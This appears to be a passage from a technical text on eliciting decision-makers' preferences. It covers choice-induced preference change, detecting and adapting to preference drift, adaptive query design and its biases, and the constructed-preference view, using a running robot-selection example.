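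In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen argued that the experiment would produce spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose 100 people each give two posters the same rating, but noise in the ratings hides that half of them like A one point more and the other half like B one point more. Everyone then chooses the poster they like more. When they rate the posters again, the noise is new, so on average the chosen poster comes out one point ahead, and this spread appears although all the preferences stayed the same. If a quarter of the people choose the wrong poster by accident, the spread is still half a point.

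The error is sorting people into groups by their choice. The choice reflects what they already preferred, so it predicts which way their second ratings will move. Chen and Risen found the same problem in an experiment with four-year-olds, who chose between two equally rated stickers, A and B, and then between the rejected one and a third sticker, C. Children who had rejected B picked it over C only 37% of the time, which looked like a new dislike of B. But stable preferences would also lead children to pick B about a third of the time, because three of the six possible orders of the stickers put A above B, and two of those three also put C above B.

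To measure the artefact, Chen and Risen asked students to rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the ones they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half the students chose between the two rankings and half chose after both, when the choice could no longer affect them. In the first experiment, with 80 students, the prints spread by 2.20 ranks when the choice came first and by 1.75 when it came last. In the second, 100 students knew they would receive the print they chose, and the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. The difference in the second experiment narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so a real effect on top of the artefact remained possible.

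In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's proof is wrong as stated, although the result holds in a particular case. The flaw in the proof does little to support the old experiments, because the students' rankings had spread before they made the choice. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) also produced spreading in a simulation with fixed preferences. The simulated spread was larger for difficult choices than for easy ones, a pattern psychologists had regarded as a sign of self-justification.

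Researchers then redesigned the experiment to remove the artefact. Some used Chen and Risen's method of comparing choices made before and after the second rating. Others made sure the choice could not reflect a preference. In one such study, participants believed they were choosing between holiday destinations shown for two milliseconds, but the screen displayed only nonsense strings. They still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destinations they thought they had picked. Izuma and Murayama combined four corrected studies and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of uncorrected studies.

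Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, used far more data, from 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants. The effect was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign of publication bias. With an effect of that size, a random person who has made a choice will show more spreading than a random person from the control group about 61% of the time. Choosing seems to change preferences, but by about a third less than the uncorrected experiments suggested.

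The effect may not extend to options described by exact numbers. In *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), people chose between a target gamble and another that was randomly assigned to be clearly better or clearly worse. Nearly everyone took the better gamble, so the random assignment largely determined who accepted the target and who rejected it. Participants then chose between the target and a new gamble that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Over eight such choices, the 586 people in the main analysis picked the target 6.05 times on average if they had accepted it before and 6.02 times if they had rejected it. However, the first choice required no tradeoff, so participants had nothing to justify afterwards. Elicitation queries describe options by their scores but do require tradeoffs, so they fall somewhere between this experiment and the one with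 art prints.

Elicitation software can easily make random error look like a correction or a change of preference if it repeats only the questions with surprising answers. Someone with a weight of 0.6 picks P3 over P2 31% of the time. If the software repeats the pair only after they pick P3, they will switch to P2 69% of the time. If it repeats the pair whatever they answered, the two answers will differ 43% of the time. The software should therefore select the pairs to repeat before it receives the answers.

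### Signs of a real change

If the decision-maker's weight on speed has fallen, their reversals should favour energy saving, whereas random slips on well-chosen pairs can favour either speed or energy saving. At a speed weight of 0.6, a slip on P2 against P1 favours speed, while a slip on P2 against P3 favours energy saving. If slips are equally likely in either direction, the chance that six all go the same way is 1 in 32. This calculation fails if the software repeats only pairs in which the decision-maker first chose the faster robot, because every reversal then has to favour energy saving.

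A real change should also last. A slip usually disappears when the question is repeated, while Birnbaum's student kept to the new pattern until the end. But the effect of a misleading layout can last just as long, so the later questions need a different layout.

A real change of preference is also more likely if the changed answers all point to one objective. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, give the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly for taste. Choosing between them makes the person think about health, and afterwards they rate the orange higher because health now counts for more. If something similar happened with the robots, a single new weight would explain most of the reversals, including ones on pairs the person had not seen when the change began. But a person who started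 misreading the energy column would produce the same pattern, so the software should ask them to confirm what the scores mean.

A person's own explanation is weaker evidence than it seems, since many participants in Wu's experiment justified choices they had not made. An explanation like "I care more about energy now" adds little to the answers. "The depot has only two chargers" is more useful, because someone can check it and use it to predict which other answers should change.

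A real change is also much more likely if the reversals begin just after the decision-maker hears about the chargers than if they are spread over the whole session. The software can ask about new information at fixed points and record the replies before it shows the next pair. News about which robots are achievable does not make a real change more likely, because it should not affect a choice between two robots on the screen. The absence of news does not rule out a real change, since Birnbaum's students received none.

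### How many repeats a test needs

Estimating a general rate of change takes far more questions than one decision-maker will answer. To distinguish an 18% mismatch rate on close repeats from a 34% rate on distant ones, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 120 repeats of each kind. With ten of each, the expected numbers of mismatches are 1.8 and 3.4, a difference that chance could easily reverse. The method therefore suits long experiments or, for estimating how often preferences change in general, data from many people.

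Testing for one particular change takes far fewer questions. Suppose the software is testing whether the weight on speed has fallen from 0.6 to about 0.35. P1 against P4 and P2 against P4 are good pairs for this, because that change would reverse which robot is better in both, and the gaps are fairly wide before and after. The software presents each pair twice early on and twice late, which takes eight questions, six of them repeats. The clearest sign of a change would be four early answers that favour the faster robot and four late ones that favour P4.

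If the preference has not changed and the answers are independent, this result is rare whatever the person's error rate. Someone who picks the faster robot with probability q has a q²(1 − q)² chance of choosing it in both early answers and rejecting it in both late ones, which is at most 1/16. For both pairs, the chance is at most 1 in 256. But with β at 20, a person whose weight fell to 0.35 would give all eight answers in this pattern only about 42% of the time. If some answers break the pattern, the preference may still have changed, and the software should compare how well the old and new weights explain all the answers.

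Eight questions are a large part of a 20-question session, so the test is worth running only if the possible change would alter the recommended solution. The software also has to repeat the question early in the session, before anyone suspects a change. If it waits for a surprising answer, it will have only one early answer to compare it with, and repeating the question late in the session cannot make up for that, as the first table shows.

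## Adapting when preferences drift

Once there is good reason to think that a preference has changed, the software has to set a new weight for the earlier answers. Keeping them at full weight holds the estimate near the old preference, but discarding them may leave only a handful of answers to learn from.

Campigotto knew of no interactive method designed for this problem in 2010, when he worked with Andrea Passerini and Roberto Battiti to extend one called BC-EMO. BC-EMO is an evolutionary search. Every 100 generations, it asks the decision-maker to put a batch of five or ten solutions in order. It learns a utility function from the answers with a support vector machine for ranking, and uses that function to select the solutions that produce the next generation. The extension adds these steps whenever a new batch arrives:

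1. Predict the order of the new solutions with the current utility function, and measure the accuracy of the prediction.
2. Subtract this accuracy from the previous one. Call the fall x.
3. If x is 0.1 or less, leave the earlier answers and the search population alone.
4. If x is between 0.1 and 0.5, multiply the weight of every earlier answer by 1 − x. If x is 0.5 or more, discard those answers.
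5. After any fall above 0.1, restart the search from a random population.
6. Learn a new utility function. If its accuracy is below 0.5, discard it and all the earlier answers, and search the whole Pareto front without preferences until the next batch.

If accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.6, each earlier answer keeps 70% of its weight. That discount is mild when there are many earlier answers, since five old batches would still count for 3.5 times as much as the new one. The rule also has an odd jump, with the old answers' weight dropping from about half to zero when the fall in accuracy reaches 0.5.

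The test problem, DTLZ6, had two objectives and a Pareto front in several separate pieces. A simulated decision-maker used five utility functions in turn, each giving the first objective more importance relative to the second. The utility function changed at generations 300, 600, 900 and 1,200 of 2,000, which moved the best solution from one piece of the front to another. Campigotto measured how far each result was from the solution the search finds when it knows the true utility function, and took the median of 500 runs.

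The original BC-EMO recovered only from the first change, and its error passed 35% after the last one. A version that learned only from the newest batch still had an error above 30% between generations 900 and 1,200, but it recovered fully from the last change within three batches. With ten solutions per batch, the drift extension came within 1% of the best solution two batches after both the third and fourth changes. It did not fully recover from the second change before the third occurred.

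The restart, rather than better forgetting, may be the main reason for this success. The original version failed because its population got trapped near the best solutions for the first two utility functions. The version that used only the newest batch forgot faster than the extension but still missed two changes in a row, so its population was probably trapped too. Campigotto did not test the restart without the discount, so either one could explain most of the improvement.

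### False alarms

The experiment also left out a decision-maker whose preferences stay the same. Suppose the utility function predicts 90% of pairs correctly on average and nothing ever changes. A ranking of five solutions contains ten pairs. If the ten predictions are independent, the chance of getting seven or fewer right is

1 − (0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 45 × 0.9⁸ × 0.1²) = 0.07.

So 7% of batches would set off the alarm without any drift, and the chance of at least one false alarm in ten batches is 52%. If the previous accuracy also came from only ten pairs, the false alarm rate would be 12% per batch. The pairs are also not independent, because a single misplaced solution can put up to four of them in the wrong order. This probably makes large falls even more common.

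Raising the threshold to 0.2 would cut the rate from 7% to 1%, but the software would then detect a real fall in accuracy from 0.9 to 0.7 only 35% of the time, instead of 62%.

Accuracy can also fall when preferences haven't drifted. For a person with a weight of 0.6 on speed and β at 20, even the true utility function predicts 98.5% of choices between P2 and P5 but only 69% of choices between P2 and P3. A search that moves from easy pairs to close ones would therefore discount the earlier answers by about 30%, although they are still valid. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey, lists preference drift and changes in the reliability of feedback as separate things to test for. BC-EMO would confuse the two, because its accuracy also falls when the decision-maker is tired. It would be better to compare the accuracy with the level the response noise model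 predicts for the pairs in that batch.

A false alarm is harmful mainly because it triggers a restart, which discards the solutions found so far. Shavarani and colleagues describe a safer approach from earlier work, in which the software archives past solutions and brings back those close to the new region of interest.

### When different objectives start to matter

Shavarani and colleagues also studied a more drastic kind of drift, in which people begin to care about objectives they used to ignore. Their problems had 4, 10 or 20 objectives, but only two mattered to the simulated decision-maker at first. The decision-maker ranked five solutions in each of nine interactions, and their preferences changed once, at the third. To create the change, the researchers paired an objective that mattered, a, with one that did not, b, and mixed their scores before the decision-maker judged them:

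new a = (1 − γ) × a + γ × b

new b = (1 − γ) × b + γ × a.

At γ = 0 nothing changes, at γ = 0.5 both objectives matter equally, and at γ = 1 they swap roles.

After each interaction, the software worked out which objectives best explained the newest ranking. If these included one that the search was not currently optimizing, it concluded that preferences had changed. Shavarani and colleagues compared three ways of treating the earlier rankings:

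| Policy | Rankings the software learns from | Quality of the final solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all answers | every ranking so far | in between |
| Keep only the latest | the newest ranking | worst at every γ |
| Reset on detection | those since the last detected change | best at every γ, especially after large changes |

The results during the session were more mixed. When preferences did not change, there was a wide gap between keeping all answers and resetting when a change was detected. The gap narrowed as γ rose, and at γ = 0.75 resetting was ahead in the early interactions. This suggests that keeping all answers worked better mid-session when preferences had changed little, perhaps because some resets were false alarms.

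With only five solutions, false alarms are likely. An irrelevant objective has a 1 in 60 chance of ranking them in exactly the person's order or exactly the reverse. If there are 18 such objectives and they are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 26%.

The detection rule can also miss an important change, such as a fall in the robot decision-maker's weight on speed from 0.6 to 0.35. Both speed and energy saving mattered before, and both still matter, so the rule detects nothing. The accuracy check in BC-EMO could catch this change.

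Keeping only the latest answers performed worst here, but in Campigotto's test it eventually did better than keeping all of them. This may be because of how often preferences changed. Campigotto's decision-maker changed preferences four times, so most old answers were out of date by the end and discarding them did little harm.

### How fast to forget

Software can also discard or down-weight old answers at a steady rate, without trying to detect changes. With a sliding window, it learns only from the last L answers. With exponential forgetting, it multiplies the weight of every old answer by a constant, such as 0.8, whenever a new one arrives. At 0.8, the total weight of all answers never exceeds that of five new ones.

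Bayesian models describe how the weight itself might change. In a random walk, the weight moves by a small random amount before each question. The software widens its estimate a little to allow for this, then updates it as usual. In a change-point model, the weight stays constant except for a small chance, at each question, of jumping to a new value. The software calculates the probability of each possible time for the last jump, then averages the corresponding estimates, weighted by those probabilities.

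Suppose the weight on speed is either 0.6 or 0.35, and β is 20. The decision-maker picks P2 over P4 six times, and then picks P4 every time after that. The table gives the probability that each method assigns to the lower weight. With only two possible weights, the random walk and the change-point model work the same way, so they share a row.

| Method | After one P4 | After two | After three | After four |
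|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all answers | 0.1% | 1% | 13% | 63% |
| Window of four answers | 10% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Exponential forgetting, factor 0.8 | 11% | 68% | 96% | 99% |
| 5% chance of a change per question | 44% | 90% | 99% | 99% |

The forgetting methods detect the change after two choices of P4, whereas the method that keeps all answers needs four. However, someone whose weight is still 0.6 picks P4 by mistake 7% of the time. After one such mistake, the model in the last row has an average weight of 0.49, which changes its recommendation from P2 to P3. The model recovers quickly, because another choice of P2 brings the probability of the lower weight back down to 14%.

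The two Bayesian models behave differently when many weights are possible. A random walk with steps of about 0.02 needs at least a dozen steps to fall from 0.6 to 0.35, so the model will treat the new answers as slips for some time. The random walk suits gradual learning, like the car buyer's on test drives, while a change-point model suits sudden news, such as the depot having only two chargers.

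Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, derive how much history to use when preferences drift steadily. If L is the number of past steps used, their bound on the average error is

error ≤ A/√L + D × (L + 1)/√2.

D is the speed of the drift, and A is larger when each step carries less information. A longer history averages out more noise, which shrinks A/√L, but it also includes more outdated information, which increases the other term. The best L is proportional to (A/D)^(2/3), so if preferences drift eight times more slowly, the best history is four times as long and the lowest bound is half as large. The best history is also longer when answers are noisier, even though more of it will be out of date.

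Discounting old answers too quickly makes the estimate follow every slip, while discounting them too slowly makes it describe the person as they used to be. The formula balances these errors only if the analyst knows how fast the preferences drift. Twenty answers are far too few to estimate that speed, so the analyst has to take it from data on other people or from what is known about the situation.

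### Forgetting only what has changed

Some old answers can remain useful after a preference changes. Suppose the robot decision-maker also cares about noise, and then gives energy saving more weight. They may still trade speed against noise at the same rate, in which case their earlier choices between robots with equal energy saving are still good evidence. Shavarani and colleagues suggest that their reset could work better if it kept the old answers that agree with the new preferences.

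*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) applies this idea to a program that picks chatbot responses for individual users. The program predicts how a user will rate each response and tracks its uncertainty about different combinations of features. If a prediction is further off than usual for that user, the program raises its uncertainty about the features of that response only, and tries more responses like that one.

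The test used real ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models. To simulate drift, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy inverted every rating from half the people, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite.

| Method | Average rating after the change (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Selective forgetting | 0.641 |
| Full reset of certainty after large errors | 0.621 |
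| No forgetting, always picks the highest prediction | 0.601 |
| Exponential forgetting, factor 0.99 | 0.581 |
| Sliding window of 1,000 | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| No learning after the change | 0.541 |

The sliding window did barely better than choosing at random. In these methods, forgetting applies to the program's certainty, which controls how much it explores. The predictions themselves come from the same schedule of updates, so the result is weak evidence against using a window to estimate a utility function.

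The test is also weak evidence for selective forgetting, because inverting all of someone's ratings changes every preference at once, and the method is meant for partial changes. When the change was spread over several rounds, the program finished only 0.002 ahead of the same program without selective forgetting.

The method does limit the harm from false alarms, which lead only to some extra exploration, whereas in BC-EMO they restart the search. The program lowered its certainty in about 40% of interactions, but with no drift it still scored 0.681, compared with 0.684 for always picking the highest prediction.

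Exploration also helped in *PREFER* (2026), which describes a program that summarizes reviews according to what each reader cares about. When a simulated reader's interest moved gradually from one aspect to another, the program's estimates lagged because feedback came only after each summary. A version that selected its evidence partly at random recovered better than one that did not. The random selection may have kept it from getting stuck on the aspects that mattered early on.

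*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes storing preferences, such as a favourite drink, as explicit entries that feedback can revise. This makes selective forgetting simple, since replacing one entry does not change the others. Selective forgetting is harder with tradeoffs, because one comparison usually depends on several weights.

### Policies that switch without retraining

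After the estimate changes, the software still has to find a solution that fits it, which can take BC-EMO hundreds of generations. Multi-objective reinforcement learning can do most of this search in advance by training a policy that takes the weights as an extra input, with a new random set of weights for each episode. Changing the input later changes the behaviour immediately, as with the simulated trucks. *PCHC* (2026) uses the same approach to control humanoid robots.

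de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, demonstrate such a switch in the game Tetris. For the first 500 steps, the weights were split equally between dropping pieces quickly and making combos. Then the researchers put all the weight on rotating pieces. After a short lag, the program rotated them much more often, without any retraining.

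Not every policy follows its weights this well. De las Heras Molins and colleagues measure this by the rank correlation between an objective's weight and its return. A correlation of 1 means that more weight always brings a higher return. The three Tetris objectives had correlations between 0.70 and 0.87. In the game Snake, one objective had a correlation of 0.96 but another had −0.66, so giving the second more weight tended to lower its return. Standard quality measures can fail to detect this problem. In a third game, a policy that did not use the weights at all scored higher on two common measures than the one that did.

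A policy that responds the wrong way could make preferences seem to drift when they haven't. Suppose the decision-maker raises the weight on energy saving and the robot then uses more energy. They may raise the weight again, and software that treats these requests as preferences will record a growing preference for saving energy. Asking people to compare measured returns avoids this problem.

The stated weights may also be out of date. Bui and Huynh's policy therefore combines them with weights that it infers from recent history:

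weights used = (1 − α) × stated weights + α × inferred weights.

The number α gets smaller as the inference becomes less certain. In eight simulated control tasks with drifting preferences, this policy earned a higher weighted reward than the three alternatives in every task, though the lead was sometimes tiny (7.08 against 7.03 when controlling a building's energy use). But its history consists of states, actions, rewards, costs and stated requirements, with no judgments by a person. The true weights do not affect the rewards or costs, so anything the policy learns about them must come from the stated weights. Bui and Huynh have therefore shown that the policy can smooth a noisy signal, but not that it can discover a change nobody has mentioned.

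A policy that switches instantly will also follow every mistaken answer. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with a separate program that adjusts the weights on its objectives as conditions change. Training penalizes abrupt adjustments, more heavily when the robot is stable. Elicitation software could limit adjustments in the same way, and relax the limit when the decision-maker reports new information.

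Fast switching does not help if the utility function changes form, for instance because the decision-maker learns that slow robots miss their delivery window.

When a linear function does fit, the software can keep two estimates, one based on all the answers and one that quickly discounts older answers. As long as both recommend the same policy, it does not matter whether the person's preferences have drifted. If one recommends P2 and the other P4, the next question can ask the person to choose between those two robots, because the answer will directly inform the choice the person has to make.

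## Choosing queries when the choice affects the answers

Comparing two leading candidates is useful late in a session, but earlier there are many candidates and the software has to decide which pair to show. Adaptive methods use the answers so far to find a pair for which the answer is hard to predict.

A question rules out the most weights, on average, when those still possible are evenly split between its two options. Suppose a share p of these weights favours one option and the rest favour the other. If all the weights are equally likely, the share that remains after an accurate answer averages p² + (1 − p)², which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.82 for a 90–10 split. Toubia, Hauser and Simester, in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, call an even split "choice balance".

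With three or more objectives, many different cuts would halve the region of possible weights. Their method prefers a cut across the region's longest dimension, where the weights are least certain:

1. Find the centre of the region and its longest axis.
2. Find the two points where the axis meets the boundary. Each point is a set of weights.
3. For each set, find the option it favours most, subject to a limit on the option's utility at the centre. The limit is the same for both, so the two options are about equally good there.
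4. Ask the person to choose, cut the region and repeat.

Successive cuts can turn out nearly parallel, which leaves the region long in other directions. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (June 2026) avoids this by fixing the cuts first and then constructing options to match. With N objectives, each round makes N − 1 cuts at right angles to one another, all through the centre of the smallest ball that contains the region. Each round multiplies the guaranteed bound on the estimation error by √(1 − 1/(N − 1)). Halving the bound takes four questions with three objectives, but 140 with the eleven objectives of the Amsterdam traffic problem. The actual error can fall much faster than the bound.

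The 2026 paper works through four questions for a simulated person who has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and answers without error. The last column of the table shows how often a real person would err under the logistic model with β = 20.

| Question | Utility gap between the options | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.186 | 2% |
| 3 | 0.127 | 7% |
| 4 | 0.043 | 30% |

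A question can split the software's uncertainty evenly without being a close choice for the person. Toubia, Hauser and Simester make this point, and saw no sign of fatigue among 354 people who answered such questions about executive education. But as the region of plausible weights shrinks around the true weights, questions that split it evenly increasingly become near-ties for the person.

### How a small push steers a session

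Near-ties are also the questions that the screen influences most. For the robot decision-maker with a weight of 0.6 on speed and β at 20, P2 leads P3 by only 0.04 of utility and P5 by 0.21. If the layout makes P2 look worse by 0.05, the chance that the person picks P2 over P3 falls from 69% to 45%, while the chance that they pick P2 over P5 falls only from 98.5% to 96%.

The pushed answer then affects which pair the software shows next. Suppose the software starts with every weight from 0 to 1 equally likely, updates with Bayes' rule, and always shows the pair whose switching point is closest to the median of its estimate. It begins with P2 and P3, whose switching point is 0.5. If the person picks P2, the median rises to 0.73 and the next pair is P1 and P2. If they pick P3, the median falls to 0.27 and the next pair is P4 and P5.

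The first path puts P2 in another near-tie, this time with P1. If the layout puts P2 at a disadvantage again, P2's chance of beating P1 falls from 65% to 40%, and its chance of winning both comparisons is 18%, compared with 45% without the layout effect.

On the second path, the person will probably pick P4 over P5, which is correct but does little to offset the previous answer. The average weight is now 0.41, so the software recommends P3. The next pair happens to be P2 and P5, which contrast so clearly that the person has a 96% chance of picking P2 despite the layout. That answer raises the average weight to 0.57, and the software then recommends P2.

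Software that assumes error-free answers cannot recover like this, because it has already ruled out the true weight. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Garcia, 2007) used simulated surveys of eight questions to compare two versions of the polyhedral method, one that assumes no errors and one that assumes a constant error rate. It also tested random questions and a fixed set in which the features varied independently. The table gives the estimation error, so lower is better.

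| Simulated people | Random | Fixed set | Adaptive, assuming no errors | Adaptive, allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy answers, similar tastes | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.630 | 0.612 |
| Noisy answers, varied tastes | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.599 | 0.586 |
| Accurate answers, similar tastes | 0.489 | 0.450 | 0.441 | 0.438 |
| Accurate answers, varied tastes | 0.583 | 0.562 | 0.497 | 0.487 |

Adapting the questions helped most when tastes varied. When tastes were similar and answers were noisy, the fixed set of questions did slightly better than both adaptive versions. The simulated errors were independent, so the results do not show how well either version works when the layout biases every answer in the same direction.

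### The dispute over adaptive questions

Market researchers have argued about whether adaptive questions bias the results even when nothing on the screen influences the answers. *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis* (Hauser and Toubia, 2005) studied a popular commercial program for conjoint analysis, which estimates how much people value each feature of a product from their judgments of whole products. The program asked people to rate how strongly they preferred one product to another, and used their earlier answers to find pairs it predicted they would like almost equally.

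Hauser and Toubia trace the bias to a "winner's curse", a term from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Suppose ten pairs all have a true difference of 10, but the program's predictions range from 4 to 16 because of errors in earlier answers. It selects the pair with a predicted difference of 4, which looks the most balanced. The person's answer is 10 on average, so the program raises its estimates. Small feature values rise proportionally more, because in a balanced question two minor features often have to offset one major feature.

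In a simulation with 1,000 people and 20 questions each, the estimated value of a feature was 18% too high on average when its true value was 10, and 12% too high when its true value was 100. The value of a lower price was among the most overestimated. As a result, the estimated willingness to pay for the best feature was $142 instead of $150, enough to make a company drop a feature that cost $145. When Hauser and Toubia kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, the bias disappeared. This is strong evidence for their explanation, because the new errors had not affected which questions were chosen.

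The bias also grew over roughly the first 20 questions. An analyst watching the estimates rise could mistake this for preference drift.

Results were less clear with real data. In a study of laptop bags, 80 people answered adaptive questions and 88 answered a fixed set. The estimated values were 42% larger on average in the adaptive group, but some of that gap could reflect differences between the two groups. The estimated response error was also 16% larger for the adaptive questions, which did not support some researchers' hope that balanced questions would make people answer more carefully.

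Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, accept that the bias exists but argue that it does not matter once the data are in. Sawtooth Software (2008), which sells the program, published a conference version of their argument. It starts from the probability of everything that happened in the session:

P(questions and answers | w) = Π P(answerₜ | w, questionₜ) × P(questionₜ | earlier answers).

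The symbol Π means that the terms for all the questions are multiplied together. The last factor is the probability that the software asked this question, given the earlier answers. It does not contain the person's weight, w, because the software chooses each question using only those answers. The factor cancels out of Bayes' rule, so the analyst can update as if the questions had been fixed in advance.

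In the conference paper's small example, the ratings of two features determine the third question. The features' true values are 1 and 2, but the usual least-squares estimates average 1.20 and 2.41 over many simulated surveys. Both sides accept results like these but disagree about their relevance. Bias describes the average over many hypothetical repetitions of the survey with the same true values, whereas a Bayesian analysis estimates which values are plausible given the answers collected. If people's weights vary as the prior assumes and the noise model is right, weights to which the software assigns a 30% probability will be correct 30% of the time, however it chose its questions.

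For one decision-maker with one set of answers, the second question is more relevant. The original bias also concerns ratings. Hauser and Toubia tested an adaptive method that asked for choices and found no significant bias of this kind.

### When the reply holds

The argument by Liu and colleagues holds only if the analyst keeps every answer that influenced a question. Suppose the software shows P2 and P3, repeats the pair if the person picks P3, and saves only the last answer. Someone who picks P2 69% of the time will have P2 on record 90% of the time. An analyst who treats these records as ordinary answers would put P2's lead at 0.11 instead of 0.04. Saving both answers avoids the error. In their wine study, Toubia and colleagues cited this argument as their reason for using people's initial ratings of features both to choose questions and to estimate preferences.

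The choice of question must also depend only on recorded information. An analyst who picks the next pair after noticing that the person hesitated uses evidence about w that the formula leaves out.

Even with complete records, the reply fails if P(answer | w, question) is wrong. Under the layout effect, the person picks P2 over P3 45% of the time, but the model predicts 69% at their true weight. Repeating the pair many times in the same layout would bring the estimate to w = 0.475, and the software would recommend P3 with growing confidence. The factor for choosing the question still cancels, but the adaptive rule determines how often the person sees the pairs the model predicts worst.

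Errors that carry over from one answer to the next, such as a misread column, cause a similar problem because the formula treats the answers as independent. The extra response error in the laptop study suggests that β might be lower for the pairs that the software tends to select, which would also make the formula inaccurate.

A better model can restore the argument in some cases. For instance, the software could add a position term to the utility gap and estimate it along with w. But it would then have to learn another unknown from about 20 answers, and the model would still miss any effect that nobody thought to include.

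### Query designs and their costs

Randomising the side on which each option appears doesn't itself add questions, but it turns the layout bias into extra noise, so the software needs more answers to reach the same certainty. If the layout raises or lowers P2's lead over P3 by 0.05 with equal probability, the person picks P2 65% of the time on average, close to the 69% without any layout effect. The effect is the same as if β had fallen from 20 to 16.

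Randomising the order in which options appear has the same limitation. It helps only on average, while a decision may need to be sound in every case, as Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026) point out in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*. They model voters who see projects one at a time and approve a project only if it is acceptable and better than every project they have already seen. Suppose two voters prefer project a, three prefer b, and all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees their favourite first, b wins by three approvals to two. If everyone sees a first, a wins by five to three, although no preference has changed.

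Repeating a near-tied comparison with the sides swapped balances position within the session. Three independent answers to P2 against P3 would raise the chance of a correct majority from 69% to 77%, a modest gain for two extra questions. Without the swap, in the layout that works against P2, three answers would lower that chance from 45% to 43%.

Clearer contrasts may achieve more. P2 and P3 are not the only robots that split the initial range of weights near the middle:

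| Better option, then worse | Switching point | Correct answers | Correct when the layout takes 0.05 from the better option | Weight inferred from many such answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2, P3 | 0.50 | 69% | 45% | 0.475 |
| P1, P4 | 0.52 | 88% | 73% | 0.56 |
| P1, P5 | 0.48 | 97% | 93% | 0.57 |

Under the logistic model, the information that an answer gives about w is β² × s² × P(1 − P), where P is the probability of a correct answer and s is how fast the utility gap changes with w. P(1 − P) is largest for an exact tie. But s is 0.4 for the pair P2 and P3, and 1.25 for the pair P1 and P4, so comparing P1 with P4 is almost five times as informative for this person, even though that pair is further from a tie.

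That advantage depends on the noise model. If accuracy depends on the gap divided by how dissimilar the options are, as in the comparison-complexity model, the person answers correctly 69%, 66% and 72% of the time on these three pairs, so the wider contrasts improve accuracy little or not at all. P1 and P5 are also the extremes of the front and may become anchors. Comparing P1 with P4 therefore seems a reasonable first question, and the software can repeat that question to check the noise model.

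An indifference option lets people report a tie instead of picking a side because of the layout. With the tie threshold of 0.03 used earlier, the person facing the unfavourable layout would wrongly choose P3 40% of the time, compared with 55% without the option, and would report a tie 29% of the time. However, some people will use the option to avoid difficult comparisons, and the software would then wrongly treat their reluctance as a sign of a small utility gap.

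Choosing some queries at random shows whether the model also predicts answers to questions it did not select. In the wine study, 2,255 people answered sets of twelve questions, and the last two in each set were random. In a session of 20 questions, three or four random ones would detect only large failures. Random questions are also less informative than adaptive ones. In the simulations with accurate answers and varied tastes, asking only random questions produced an estimation error 20% higher than that of the best adaptive method in the table. The software should add the answers to the random questions to its estimate after using them as a test.

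The most direct way to check whether answers and queries influence each other is to run two sequences of queries in parallel. The sequences start with different pairs, and each new question depends only on earlier answers in the same sequence. One sequence also reverses the sides on which the options appear and the order of the objectives. Alternating between the sequences keeps fatigue and learning about equal across them. If something biases an early answer, it can then affect the choice of later questions only in that sequence, so comparing the two can expose its influence.

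With 20 questions, each sequence gets only ten, so the two may recommend different robots by chance, especially when the best robots are about equally good. If they recommend the same robot, it may still be the wrong one, because a confusing description of energy saving would affect both sequences. If they disagree, the software can pool all the answers for its estimate and show the person the two recommended robots side by side twice, swapping their positions the second time.

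## Whether elicitation creates the preferences it records

When two parallel sequences of queries lead the same person to different robots, asking which robot they really prefer assumes that a preference existed before either sequence began. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes two views. One is that a value, like body temperature, exists before anyone measures it, although the reading may be off. The other, which Slovic thinks fits the research better, is that people often build the value while answering.

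### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The main evidence for the constructed-preference view comes from asking for the same preference in two ways. Lichtenstein and Slovic did this in a Las Vegas casino, using two bets that each gained nine chips on average. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

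Gamblers chose between a safer bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They chose the two bets about equally often, but priced the long shot higher 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the long shot higher.

Slovic attributes this to scale compatibility, the same bias that affects even swaps. A price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the risk. When they choose, they pay more attention to the probabilities. In a later experiment, replacing money prizes with things like cinema passes and dinners cut the rate of reversals from 41% to 24%.

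The same thing happens without gambles. When respondents chose between two road safety programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the programmes with one number missing and filled it in to make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People seem to give the most important objective more weight when they choose than when they supply a matching number.

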